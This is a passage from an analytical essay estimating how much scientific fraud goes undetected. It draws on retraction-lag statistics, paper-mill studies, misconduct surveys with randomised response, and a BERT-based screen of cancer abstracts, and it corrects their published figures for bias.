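The pattern he found can even reverse when researchers choose whether to share their data, as they could in the trials of a fertility treatment pooled by *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*. The reviewers excluded one of the eight trials with patient-level data, while all 14 full papers without it failed the checklist, mostly over registration, sample size or the main outcome. Trials with data looked worse at *Anaesthesia* because an editor had demanded the files and searched them. They looked better in the fertility review, probably in part because researchers with a well-run trial are more willing to share. The reviewers also used a different tool for each group.

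Ioannidis himself gives an example that suggests fabrication is not widespread. He and his colleagues requested the data behind trials in the *BMJ* and *PLoS Medicine*, two journals that require authors to share it. Almost half of the authors did, and the reanalysis gave results very similar to the published ones. But honest authors were probably more likely to respond, and an invented data file will also reproduce the results calculated from it.

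## How long does fraud stay hidden, and is it becoming more common?

An audit shows how many bad papers a group contains when someone checks it. Retraction databases show how long each retracted paper stood before its journal acted, which gives some idea of how many recent frauds have yet to come out. People also use retraction dates to argue that fraud is increasing. Both inferences are difficult because the databases leave out frauds that nobody caught.

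### What a retraction database records

An entry in the Retraction Watch Database typically lists the paper's title, authors, institutions, journal and publisher, the dates of publication and retraction, and one or more reasons for the retraction. It does not list when someone first suspected the paper. The retraction lag, the time from publication to retraction, therefore includes both the time people took to discover the problem and the time the journal took to act on it.

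Most figures for the time to retraction cover all retractions, including those for honest errors. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?*, sorted 15,461 retracted papers published between 2012 and 2021 by the reason for retraction. Journals blamed falsification or manipulation for 25 percent and mistakes for 21 percent. For 29 percent, the reason was missing or too vague to classify.

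Databases also differ in what they cover. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used Amend, which gathers notices from journals' own websites. Amend held more than 62,000 papers in English by the end of 2025 and leaves out conference abstracts. It has more than 14,000 retraction notices for 2023, while the usually quoted figure is a little over 10,000.

### From publication to retraction

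*Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025; published in *Research Policy* in 2026) measured the lag between publication and retraction for 25,480 research articles. The average was 1,045 days, or nearly three years, and the median was 640 days, or about 21 months. The average is much higher because a minority of articles had very long lags, the longest being 81 years. A quarter of the articles were retracted in less than 285 days, and another quarter took more than 1,387 days.

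Fraud probably stays hidden longer than these figures suggest. Joëts and Mignon compared papers, holding features such as subject, region and year of publication constant. Papers with data problems lasted 51 percent longer before being withdrawn than papers withdrawn for unspecified reasons, while papers with faulty references lasted 17 percent less time. Zheng and colleagues cite older studies in which the lag was 28 to 40 months for misconduct and 23 to 24 months for honest mistakes.

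*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly publications, to study papers published from 1992 to 2021. The median lag between publication and retraction was about two years for papers from the last decade of that period and about 21 years for papers from 1992. Half of the retractions of 1992 papers therefore came in or after 2013, just after PubPeer opened. Many of the old papers were probably retracted because people had started looking, so the longer lag doesn't mean that fakes from 1992 were ten times harder to spot.

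Zheng and colleagues tested more directly whether attention shortens the lag. They took papers with at least nine news mentions before retraction and matched each with three retracted papers from the same field that had no mentions but had similar dates, journals and authors. Journals retracted the widely covered papers sooner. Heavy attention on X was also associated with faster retraction, but heavy attention on blogs made no clear difference. Coverage may have helped expose the faults, although some of it may have been about faults that were already public. But fewer than 5 percent of the retracted papers had appeared in the news at all before retraction.

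PubPeer's statistics help to separate the time it takes to discover a problem from the time a journal takes to respond. The site began publishing them in November 2026, as Retraction Watch reported. Journals have retracted 59,843 papers since PubPeer's launch in October 2012, and readers had commented on 20,784 of them (about 35 percent) before the retraction. For those papers, the median time from the first public comment to the retraction was 10 months. The other 65 percent had no earlier PubPeer comment, so publishers must have learned of those problems in some other way.

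The 10-month median covers only papers that journals eventually retracted, so it excludes those that drew comments but were never retracted. Journals had taken no action on about 300 of the papers on Elisabeth Bik's list more than ten years after she reported most of them.

### Why the latest years always look cleaner

Even if the same share of papers were fraudulent every year, a graph of retractions by year of publication would drop at the end. Critics have had more than ten years to catch the fakes from 2015, but only about a year to catch those from 2025.

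Zhou and colleagues found this drop in every discipline. The retraction rate in their data peaks at 43 per 10,000 for papers published in 2022 and then falls. They attribute the fall to the lag between publication and retraction, and mark the latest years as incomplete. Some of the fall may be real, though, because mass retractions at the publisher Hindawi raised the figure for 2022.

Counting retractions by the year of the notice doesn't show whether fraud is becoming more common, because the totals depend on when publishers acted on bad papers. Journals issued more than 14,000 notices in 2023, more than 10,000 in 2024 and more than 9,000 in 2025, but a notice from 2023 may concern a paper from the 1990s.

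An analyst who knows how long retractions usually take can correct for the missing ones:

expected final count = retractions so far ÷ F(*a*)

F(*a*) is the share of eventual retractions that happen by the time a paper reaches age *a*. If half of them happen within two years, a group of two-year-old papers with 100 retractions so far should end up with about 200. The table uses the lags Joëts and Mignon measured.

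| Age of the papers | Share of eventual retractions that have happened | Final count implied by 100 retractions so far |
|---|---|---|
| 285 days (9 months) | 25% | 400 |
| 640 days (21 months) | 50% | 200 |
| 1,387 days (3 years 10 months) | 75% | 133 |

The correction is unreliable for young papers because it multiplies the effect of chance events. If a journal retracts 50 papers at once when they are nine months old, the forecast rises by 200. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten.

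The lags are also biased, because slow retractions of recent papers have not happened yet. If journals retract 200 of one year's papers, at a steady 20 a year for ten years, they will have retracted 80 after four years, half of them within two years of publication. An analyst who looks only at those 80 will conclude that half of all retractions happen within two years, when the true share is a fifth. If the next year's papers follow the same pattern, the analyst will see 40 retractions after two years and predict a total of 80 instead of 200.

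In both large studies, recent papers could only show short lags. Venturini and colleagues used data from October 2025, so a paper from 2021 could not show a lag of five years or more. Joëts and Mignon found that the lag shrank by 7 percent with each later year of publication, which they attribute to closer scrutiny. But their data ended in 2023, so the lag would have appeared to shrink even if scrutiny had stayed the same.

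Estimating the lag only from old papers allows time for slow retractions, but it means assuming that today's frauds will emerge at the pace of the 1990s, when there was no PubPeer and no software for comparing images. If the median lag were two years, doubling the count for two-year-old papers would give the final total, but if it were 21 years, almost any count for recent papers would be a small fraction of that total.

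### Frauds that nobody ever finds

Even if we knew the lag exactly, we could predict only future retractions. Fraud that nobody ever catches has no lag, so it does not affect F(*a*).

Medical statisticians have a survival model for events that never happen to some people. If the event is the return of a cancer, for example, some patients are cured and will never have it. Applied to fraud, the model has three parts: the number of frauds published in a given year (*N*), the share of them that someone will eventually catch (*c*), and the lag among those that get caught. By age *a*,

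caught frauds = *N* × *c* × F(*a*)

share still hidden = 1 − *c* × F(*a*)

Suppose that 40 percent of frauds will eventually be discovered, half of them within two years. After two years, 80 percent are still hidden. That share then falls gradually and levels off at 60 percent.

Doctors can estimate the cured share because they know how many patients they started with and can follow those who stay well. But no one has a list of all the frauds published in a year, and the undetected ones are mixed in with millions of sound papers. From the retraction record we can estimate only the product of *N* and *c*, which can be the same for literatures with very different values of each.

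| Frauds published | Share ever caught | Retractions after two years | Retractions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 100 | 200 |
| 400 | 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 100 | 200 |
| 20,000 | 1% | 100 | 200 |

The four rows would match at every other age too, so neither waiting longer nor knowing the exact dates would distinguish them. Among frauds that get caught, the share caught by age *a* is *c* × F(*a*) ÷ *c*, and the *c* cancels out. Joëts and Mignon's survival curve includes only retracted papers, so it has to fall to zero.

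We can't conclude that most of the fraud in a group of old papers has come out just because the retractions have stopped, since they will stop at 200 in all four rows. Retractions may also start again if people return to the papers with new tools, as seems to have happened with the papers from 1992.

Estimating *c* requires a group of frauds identified regardless of whether a journal retracted them. Richardson and colleagues studied two groups that come close. For one, they combined several experts' lists of suspected paper-mill products, which the experts had found mostly by searching for unexpected similarities between papers. Journals had retracted 28.7 percent of those that appeared in OpenAlex (8,589 of 29,956).

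For the other group, Richardson and colleagues collected PubPeer reports of images that appeared in more than one paper, and linked any two papers that shared an image in a network. After they removed small clusters, the network had 2,213 papers and 4,188 links. The largest cluster contained 622 papers. They argue that the studies cannot have taken place as described, but journals had retracted only 34.1 percent of them.

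The lag explains little of this. About 91 percent of the papers in the network appeared in 2020 or earlier, which gave journals at least three years to deal with them before March 2024, the date of the retraction data. If three-quarters of the eventual retractions had already happened by then, the retracted share would end up at about 45 percent.

These figures measure what journals do after someone has found a suspicious paper, not how many such papers escape notice, but they do limit *c*. If journals retract only 29 percent of the suspected paper-mill products that experts have found, they are unlikely to retract a larger share of those that experts have missed. If the suspicions are sound, there should therefore be at least 3.5 times as many paper-mill products as retractions of them. Richardson and colleagues say experts agree that the vast majority remain undetected, which would make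 the true ratio much higher. They also estimate that only about 25 percent of suspected products will ever be retracted, which is below the current share, presumably because suspected products are increasing faster than retractions.

### Is the rise in retractions a rise in fraud?

Retractions have grown much faster than the number of published articles. According to Zhou and colleagues, the number of articles in Web of Science, a large index of journals, rose from 785,000 in 2000 to 2.8 million in 2021. Journals later retracted 140 of the articles published in 2000 and more than 11,700 of those published in 2022.

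Venturini and colleagues modelled the retraction rate per paper, which removes the effect of a growing literature. They compared three possibilities: that the rate had stayed constant, risen in a straight line or grown exponentially. Exponential growth fitted best:

rate in year *t* = starting rate × e^(*g* × years elapsed)

The estimated doubling time, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by *g*, is 5.6 years, or growth of about 13 percent a year. The rate reached 0.12 percent for papers published in 2021.

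If retractions stand for caught frauds, their rate is the prevalence of fraud multiplied by the probability of detection, so we cannot tell from the rate alone which of the two has grown. The rate doubled every 5.6 years from 1992 to 2021, making it about 36 times higher. Better detection could explain all of that growth only if journals retracted fewer than one in 36 frauds from 1992, because detection in 2021 cannot exceed 100 percent. Such a low figure is quite possible. If 1 percent of papers had been fraudulent throughout, for example, detection would have needed to rise only from 0.3 percent to 12 percent. But if journals caught a tenth of the frauds from 1992, fraud must have since become at least 3.6 times as common.

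Venturini and colleagues think editors' behaviour is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They point out that the share of active authors with a retraction has grown almost as fast as the share of papers retracted, doubling every 5.7 years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if stricter editors retracted twice as many papers, roughly twice as many authors would have a retraction, even if none behaved any worse.

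They also acknowledge that they cannot definitively separate changes in misconduct from changes in detection. In their view, the shrinking lag implies that at least part of the growth comes from better detection. Some of the shrinkage is only apparent, because some recent papers will be retracted later. But papers from the early 2010s have already had more than ten years to be retracted, so later retractions can't explain the whole fall from 21 years to about two.

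The trend also differs between countries. The retraction rate doubled every 3.5 years for papers from China, while in the United States it has recently been flat or falling. Changes in either misconduct or policing could explain the difference.

### The evidence from paper mills

Richardson and colleagues make a stronger case that one kind of fraud is growing. They estimated how quickly several counts double, and the last column of the table shows how much each would grow in ten years at the same pace.

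| Papers, by year of publication | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 15 years | 1.6 times |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 7 times |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 8 times |
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | 100 times |

The hundredfold growth is in papers that experts have identified, so it also depends on how hard they looked and how good their methods were. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that changes in detection effort could produce spurious trends, and that large-scale fraud may always have been common and only now have come to light. Three other parts of their study help show how likely that is.

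One analysis concerns *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each paper. It had published 276,956 papers and retracted 702. For each of 18,329 editors, the team calculated whether the papers they had accepted were retracted more often than chance would predict, allowing for each year's retraction rate. The team did the same for papers with PubPeer comments. With thousands of editors tested, some would look bad by chance, so the team set the threshold so that only about 5 percent of those flagged should be false alarms.

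In all, they flagged 45 editors, or 0.25 percent of the total, some of them because other flagged editors had handled their submissions. These 45 handled 1.3 percent of the journal's papers but 30.2 percent of its retracted ones. About 6 percent of the papers they accepted were retracted, compared with 0.18 percent for everyone else. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group, active between 2020 and 2023 in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted, with nearly identical notices that mention "concerns about authorship, competing interests, and peer review".

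The gap is probably due in part to the journal's own investigations, since once it distrusts an editor it has reason to recheck everything that editor accepted. Even so, a few isolated cheats are unlikely to explain the pattern. The pattern also makes the retraction count a poor guide to trends. Without the papers these 45 people handled, *PLOS ONE* would have about 490 retractions instead of 702, so a few discoveries can look like a large rise in fraud.

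In the same study, Richardson and colleagues tried to account for differences in scrutiny by comparing closely related areas of research on RNA, the molecule that carries and regulates genetic instructions. They counted both retractions and errata, the notices that correct smaller mistakes. If readers examined one area much more closely than another, it should have more errata as well as more retractions.

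The errata rate was between 1.5 and 2.5 percent for every topic. The retraction rate was about 0.1 percent for CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing method, but it peaked at about 2.5 percent for circular RNAs and about 4 percent for both long noncoding RNAs and microRNAs in cancer. Experts already suspected that paper mills favoured the three RNA topics.

Errata are an imperfect control because authors often request them after noticing a mistake in their own paper, whereas sleuths search for paper-mill products in the topics where they expect to find them. Targeted searches could therefore raise retractions without affecting errata. But searches can only find bad papers that exist, and a fortyfold difference between neighbouring topics is probably too large to be explained by attention alone. The comparison is good evidence that fraud is more common in some topics than in others. It is weaker evidence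 about change over time, because sleuths' methods improved while retractions were rising.

The third piece of evidence does not depend on anyone's ability to recognise a fake. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) is a business whose website lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. Using archived copies of the site, Richardson and colleagues found that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. In 2020 the list included 39 journals covered by Scopus, a major index of research. Scopus later dropped 13 of them, or 33 percent, compared with 0.5 percent of all the journals it covered. ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site in May 2021 and then added new ones.

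ARDA is only one company, and it may have taken customers from competitors. Its longer list of journals also doesn't show how many papers it placed. Still, better detection cannot explain why ARDA advertises six times as many journals as it did six years earlier. Together with the differences between RNA topics, this increase makes it more likely than not that paper-mill fraud is really growing, though probably more slowly than the 1.5-year doubling time suggests. None of this evidence shows whether individual scientists invent data more often than they used to, because someone like Diederik Stapel, who worked alone with made-up questionnaires, would not appear in any of these networks.

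Measuring a trend should be easier than measuring the level of fraud. If someone ran the same check on random samples of papers from different years, and it caught the same share of fakes in each, they could compare the years without knowing that share. Twice the rate of true detections would mean twice the rate of fraud, whether the check caught half of the fakes or a twentieth. But the share caught can change when cheats change their methods, for instance by switching from copied images to AI-generated ones.

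## What do scientists admit when they are asked?

An anonymous survey can reveal fraud that no check would flag, because the questions go to the people who might have committed it. It still misses fraud if those people lie, don't reply, or don't think the question describes what they did.

### Direct questions

In 2009 Fanelli combined seven surveys that asked scientists whether they had ever fabricated, falsified or altered data. Across the surveys, 0.3 to 4.9 percent said yes. The pooled estimate was 1.97 percent, with an uncertainty range of 0.9 to 4.5 percent. *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity* (Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa, 2026) reports that a 2021 update estimated almost 3 percent, but that estimate includes plagiarism.

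The wording of the question strongly affects what scientists admit. When Fanelli counted only questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the estimate fell to 1.06 percent. Scientists were also more likely to admit modifying results to improve the outcome than reporting results they knew to be untrue.

*Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty*, a survey of 70 academics in Eastern Uganda, shows the same effect on a small scale. One person admitted to falsifying data, but seven said they had changed data before or after analysing it, which could mean fraud or correcting a typing error. One person admitted to fabricating data, and six were unsure. The survey's headline rate of misconduct was 31.4 percent because it also included people who had, for example, used someone else's phrases or ideas without permission.

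Wood Central's headline *One in Five Chemists Add False Data in Peer Review, Study Finds* (2025) overstates the survey it covers. Of the 982 chemists surveyed, 22 percent had felt compelled to add text they thought was wrong while getting a paper through peer review. Adding a doubtful sentence to please a reviewer is dishonest, but it isn't inventing data.

Recent surveys still find that few researchers admit to serious misconduct. Veselska, Sirucek and colleagues (2026), in *Favorable research environment is a key determinant of research integrity*, surveyed 752 biomedical scientists in ten Central and Eastern European countries. At most 1.1 percent admitted to any one type of serious misconduct in the previous 12 months, and the most common type was presenting data misleadingly. The University of Zurich's *What drives scientific misconduct?* describes a survey of more than 15,000 researchers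 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, in which nearly half admitted to questionable practices, such as listing authors who had not contributed, while fabrication was "rare but still present".

Fanelli argues that these figures are too low, because scientists have every reason to hide fraud and hardly any to confess to fraud they didn't commit. He points to trainees in San Diego, 4.9 percent of whom said they had modified results, while 81 percent said they would select, omit or fabricate data to win a grant or publish a paper. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second question also covers milder acts and some willing trainees may never have had the occasion. But Fanelli's point about motives is hard to dispute.

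### Hiding the answer behind a die

Randomised response is a method of asking sensitive questions that lets chance protect the respondent. Each person rolls a die in private. On a 1 they must answer "yes", and on a 6 they must answer "no", whatever the truth is. On any other number they answer honestly. Nobody else sees the die, so a "yes" doesn't amount to a confession. But the researcher knows how often the die forces each answer, and can work out the rate for the whole group:

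share answering "yes" = 1/6 + (2/3 × prevalence)

Suppose 6,000 people take part and 5 percent of them have faked data. The die forces about 1,000 of them to say "yes" and another 1,000 to say "no". Of the 4,000 who answer honestly, 200 say "yes". That makes 1,200 "yes" answers, or 20 percent. Working backwards, the researcher subtracts 1/6 from 20 percent and multiplies by 3/2, which gives 5 percent. Only about 250 of the 1,200 people who said "yes" have faked data.

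*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports results from the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, which used a version of this method. 6,813 researchers completed the survey. In the previous three years, an estimated 4.3 percent had fabricated data and 4.2 percent had falsified data or materials. An estimated 8.3 percent had done at least one, with a range of uncertainty from 6.2 to 10.3 percent. This is about four times Fanelli's figure, for a much shorter period.

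One explanation is that people are more honest when they feel safe. *The analysis of randomized response “ever” and “last year” questions* cites evidence that randomized response gives more valid estimates than direct questions, especially on very sensitive subjects. One survey in Fanelli's review used this method, with coin tosses, for some of its 94 economists. They confessed no more often than those asked directly, but the survey was so small that it could have detected only an enormous difference.

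The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 6,813 respondents and a true rate of 5 percent, the margin of error would be about 0.5 percentage points for a direct question and 1.4 points with the die.

A worse problem is that some people don't give the answer the die requires. *More is not always better* questions whether all respondents understand and trust the procedure. An innocent person who rolls a 1 may refuse to give an answer that looks like a confession. Others may skip the instructions and tick a box at random. The table shows what the researcher would estimate if a tenth of respondents did one or the other, assuming that honest and dishonest scientists are equally likely to do so.

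| True prevalence | Everyone obeys the die | 10% always answer "no" | 10% answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −2.5% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 1% | −1.6% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

A researcher who gets a negative rate can tell that something has gone wrong, but an estimate of 5 percent looks ordinary even though it could come from a group with no fraud.

Disobedience on this scale is realistic. *New non-randomised model to assess the prevalence of discriminating behaviour* cites research in which correcting for it doubled the estimated prevalence. It also cites a study of whether patients took their medication, in which almost half of the respondents didn't follow the survey instructions. Sayed, Cruyff and van der Heijden (2024), in *Modeling Evasive Response Bias in Randomized Response*, compare two ways of correcting for evasive answers. One gives two groups randomizing devices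 with different odds. If everyone obeys, both groups should yield the same prevalence, so a gap between them suggests that some people don't. The other asks several sensitive questions, since someone who answers "no" more often than expected from the dice is probably ignoring them. Both corrections are designed for people who say "no" to protect themselves, not for people who answer carelessly.

Some respondents in the Dutch survey may have answered carelessly. If 4.3 percent of researchers fabricated data, 4.2 percent falsified it and 8.3 percent did at least one, then only about 0.2 percent did both. That is the overlap we would expect if the two acts were unrelated, because 4.3 percent of 4.2 percent is about 0.2 percent. People who invent data are surely more likely than others to alter it too, whereas mistakes in following the instructions on one question could easily be unrelated to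 mistakes on the next. But the margins of error are wide enough that the true overlap could be much larger. For the arts and humanities, the estimate for doing at least one (8.4 percent) is higher than the sum of the two separate estimates (6.8 percent), which is impossible for real shares of people. The 8.3 percent may be too high or too low, and it is less reliable than the size of the survey suggests.

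Another indirect method produced a far higher figure in Iran. In *Indirect measurement of research misconduct among Iranian postgraduate students of medical sciences*, Omidi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) gave each student a list of statements and asked only how many were true of them. Some students saw four harmless statements, and others saw the same four plus one about misconduct. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 percent of the second group must have counted the extra statement.

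By this method, 34 percent of the 730 students had fabricated, manipulated or deleted data, with a range from 24 to 44 percent. That wording could include students who deleted data for legitimate reasons. The team also recruited students through personal contacts and chat groups. Omidi and colleagues measured each behaviour with two different lists and averaged the results, but the lists sometimes disagreed widely. For using other people's ideas without citation, one list gave 64 percent and the other 22 percent. They mention an earlier study, using randomised response, that found rates of about 4 percent for falsifying research and about 13 percent for distorting it.

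### People who do not reply

No method of asking about misconduct gets answers from people who ignore the invitation. The Dutch team could calculate a response rate only for the eight institutions that supplied their own lists of researchers, where it was 21.2 percent. In Veselska and colleagues' survey, between 2 and 34 percent of the people invited completed the questionnaire, depending on the institution.

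Suppose that 21.2 percent of those invited replied and that the Dutch estimate is right for them. The rate among everyone invited would then be 1.8 percent if none of the others had cheated, and about 15 percent if the others had cheated twice as often as those who replied. Veselska and colleagues think dishonest researchers are more likely to ignore such surveys, which would make the true rate higher than the reported one. That seems more likely than the reverse, but nobody can confirm it from the replies alone.

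### Why scientists report more fraud by colleagues

Scientists report far more misconduct by others than by themselves. In the 12 surveys that Fanelli combined, 14.12 percent of respondents personally knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or altered data, seven times the share who admitted to it. Both percentages could be accurate even if nobody lied, because several scientists can know about the same case. If every department had 50 scientists, one of whom had faked data and seven of whom knew about a colleague's fraud, truthful answers would show 2 percent admitting to fraud and 14 percent reporting a colleague.

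A US survey published in 2008 questioned only one researcher in each department to avoid counting the same case several times. Fanelli notes that 5.2 percent of these researchers had seen fabrication or falsification in their department within three years, the lowest figure in any of the surveys about colleagues. According to CAUT's *Survey exposes surprisingly high rates of research fraud among US scientists*, the survey team extrapolated to as many as 2,325 possible cases a year, including plagiarism, and witnesses or others had reported about 58 percent of the cases to university officials.

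Respondents may also judge their colleagues more harshly than themselves. A researcher who drops an awkward measurement may think of it as tidying up, while a colleague sees it as falsification. In a Swedish study described in Lab Manager's *Researchers Overestimate Their Own Honesty*, the average researcher claimed to follow good research practice better than colleagues did. In one survey that Fanelli reviewed, 24 percent of the cases respondents had observed did not meet the federal definition of misconduct.

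For all these reasons, reports about colleagues look high compared with self-reports. But colleagues can only report what they have noticed, so these surveys still miss some of the undetected fraud that surveys were meant to capture. Stapel's students handled his data for years, and most of them would have said they knew of no fraud.

### From people to papers

If 2 percent of scientists faked one in twenty of their papers, and everyone wrote the same number of papers alone, 0.1 percent of papers would be fake. Most papers have several authors, though, and people who fake data may publish more than others. A rough conversion is

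share of papers faked = share of scientists who cheat × share of their papers that they fake × relative output × authors per paper

Relative output is the number of papers a cheat signs, divided by the average for all scientists. The number of authors matters because one cheat is enough to spoil a paper with five authors. The formula assumes that no two cheats work on the same fake paper.

| Scientists who cheat | Share of their papers faked | Relative output | Authors per paper | Share of all papers faked |
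|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 1 in 20 | 1 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 1 in 20 | 2 | 5 | 1% |
| 8.3% | 1 in 10 | 1 | 5 | 4% |

The last row is based on the Dutch estimate and assumes that each researcher was named on ten papers in three years, and that those who cheated faked one of the ten. The 1 percent matches Fanelli's guess and the 4 percent comes close to Bik's, but either figure could be too high, because some of the data that people admit to faking may never have been published.

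The least certain number in the formula is the share of papers that each cheat fakes, because surveys usually ask only whether someone has done something at least once. *Questionable Research Practices* warns that using such answers to measure how often a practice occurs in the literature can exaggerate its frequency. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, found that many researchers had used questionable practices but that few did so systematically. It is unclear whether the same is true of outright fraud. Fanelli argued in 2009 that people guilty of misconduct have usually done it more than once, but he relied on exposed cases, in which repeat offenders are bound to be overrepresented. A survey could help by asking respondents how many of their recent papers contain invented data, using randomised response to protect them.

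### Admitted fraud and recorded fraud

Surveys don't reliably show whether fraud is increasing, because newer ones use different questions, periods and methods from the older ones that produced Fanelli's 2 percent figure. Even in the older surveys, admissions fell over the years while reports about colleagues did not. Fanelli suspects that scientists became less willing to confess but behaved much the same.

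Surveys of scientists help show how little fraud ends up in official records. The US government had confirmed misconduct by one scientist in 10,000, according to the higher of the two counts Fanelli cites. If 2 percent of scientists would admit to altering data, there are 200 of them for every confirmed case. The comparison is rough, because the surveys cover several countries and an investigation would not count everything people confess to as misconduct. But even if nine in ten confessions were to something trivial, there would still be 20 admitted cheats for every confirmed one, not counting anyone who lied or did not reply.

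## Can software trained on exposed fakes count the rest?

A program can scan every abstract in a field without relying on anyone's honesty. But it has to learn from examples, and the only fakes it can learn from are ones somebody has already caught.

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt so far. The team trained a program on cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products, then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87 percent. Scancar and colleagues define a flagged paper as one whose title and abstract resemble those of retracted paper-mill papers, so the result doesn't mean that one cancer paper in ten is fake.

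### How the program learned

Scancar and colleagues suspected that paper mills, which produce manuscripts quickly, reuse templates and change little more than the technical terms. They searched the Retraction Watch Database, which labels some retractions "Paper Mill", and found 2,202 papers with that label that reported original cancer research and still had their abstracts. For comparison, they chose 2,202 cancer papers they presumed to be genuine.

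The team used BERT, a fairly small language model that can learn to sort text into categories. They split each title and abstract into sentences and labelled each sentence according to the paper it came from. The trained model estimates how likely each sentence of a new abstract is to come from a paper mill, then averages the estimates. It flags the paper if the average is above a threshold, which the team chose to keep false alarms rare.

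Scancar and colleagues tested the program on two sets of papers that they had not used to train it. The first contained 551 of the original papers, which they had held back. The second contained 3,094 suspected paper-mill products from lists compiled by sleuths and 3,100 presumably genuine papers.

| Test set | Paper-mill papers flagged (sensitivity) | Genuine papers left unflagged (specificity) | All papers classified correctly |
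|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch | 239 of 276 (86.6%) | 263 of 275 (95.6%) | 91% |
| Sleuths' lists | 2,698 of 3,094 (87.2%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99.1%) | 93% |

Both sets have imperfect labels. The "Paper Mill" tag depends on how the database's staff interpreted a retraction notice. The sleuths' lists are based on evidence of manipulated images, which people outside paper mills also produce.

### From flags to an estimate

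The earlier correction for an imperfect test comes from adding the correct flags to the false alarms. If *p* is the prevalence of paper-mill papers, the share of all papers that the program flags is

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + *p* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for *p* gives the correction itself:

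*p* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the Retraction Watch figures, this is (0.0987 + 0.9564 − 1) ÷ (0.8659 + 0.9564 − 1), or 6.7 percent. The table compares that result with two others.

| Source of the error rates | Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction Watch test | 95.6% | 6.7% | 59% |
| Sleuths' lists | 99.1% | 10.4% | 92% |
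| Hypothetical | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The two tests imply about 177,000 and 276,000 paper-mill papers. If the specificity were 90 percent, the program would flag 10 percent of papers in a literature with no fakes, slightly more than the share it actually flagged.

Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 70 percent of the flags are correct, assuming that 10 percent of cancer papers come from paper mills and that the program's specificity is about 96 percent. These assumptions don't quite fit their result, because the program would then have flagged about 12 percent of papers, not 9.87 percent.

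The published 95 percent confidence interval for the flagged share is 9.83 to 9.90 percent. It reflects only how much the share varied across repeated random samples from the 2.6 million papers, and with so many papers it hardly varied. The interval leaves out uncertainty about the program's error rates, which matters far more. The Retraction Watch test had only 12 false alarms among 275 genuine papers, too few to fix the rate precisely, so the true false alarm rate for papers of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5 percent. That alone allows a prevalence between 3 and 9 percent, a range about 80 times as wide as the published interval.

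### The genuine papers were not typical

A larger problem is that the team measured specificity on unusually good papers. To keep undetected fakes out of the genuine set, they chose papers from sources where fakes seemed unlikely. A third of the genuine papers used to develop the program came from four prestigious journals, including *Cell*. Another third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, which had no recorded paper-mill retractions in cancer research. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan, and 5 percent were Chinese papers from the same four journals.

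Few sound papers resemble the genuine ones used to train the program. For example, doctors at a Chinese hospital might publish a routine but honest study of one gene in liver cancer in a middling journal. The study may share its topic, phrasing and country with many paper-mill products. The training set included almost no genuine papers of this kind, and nobody knows how often the program flags them.

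The false alarm rate was 4.4 percent in the Retraction Watch test but only 0.9 percent in the other, which used genuine papers from the Nordic countries and the four journals but not the Taiwanese group. If the program did equally well on the Nordic and four-journal papers in both tests, about ten of the 12 false alarms in the first must have come from its roughly 88 Taiwanese and Chinese papers, and the program's specificity on those would be about 88 percent. This is guesswork from very small numbers, and Scancar and colleagues don't report which papers caused the false alarms. But if the program makes that many mistakes on highly cited work, it may well make more on ordinary work.

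Scancar and colleagues considered whether the program had merely learned to recognise Chinese scientific writing. They were somewhat reassured that 90 percent of the fakes it missed had a first author in China, compared with 47 percent of all papers in the two tests. These misses do show that the program wasn't simply flagging everything Chinese, but the comparison with 47 percent is misleading. Half of the test papers were genuine, and few of those were Chinese. If nearly all the Chinese papers in the tests were fakes, they made up about 94 percent of the fakes, so 90 percent of the misses is roughly what one would expect. The small number of false alarms isn't very reassuring either, since the tests contained few genuine Chinese papers that the program could have flagged.

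Results from the full set of cancer papers limit how large the error can be. The program flagged only 2 percent of papers from the United States, so its false alarm rate there can't be much above 2 percent. It also flagged only about 1 percent of papers from the early 2000s, before anyone had reported a paper mill. A specificity of 90 percent therefore can't apply everywhere. If there are many more false alarms than these rates suggest, they must be concentrated in particular groups of papers. The obvious candidate is papers from China, 36 percent of which were flagged, making up 68 percent of all flagged papers.

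The next table shows how much the estimate depends on Chinese papers. It assumes that the results from the sleuths' lists hold everywhere else and that sensitivity is the same in China.

| Specificity on Chinese papers | Estimated prevalence in China | Estimated prevalence worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 40% | 10.4% |
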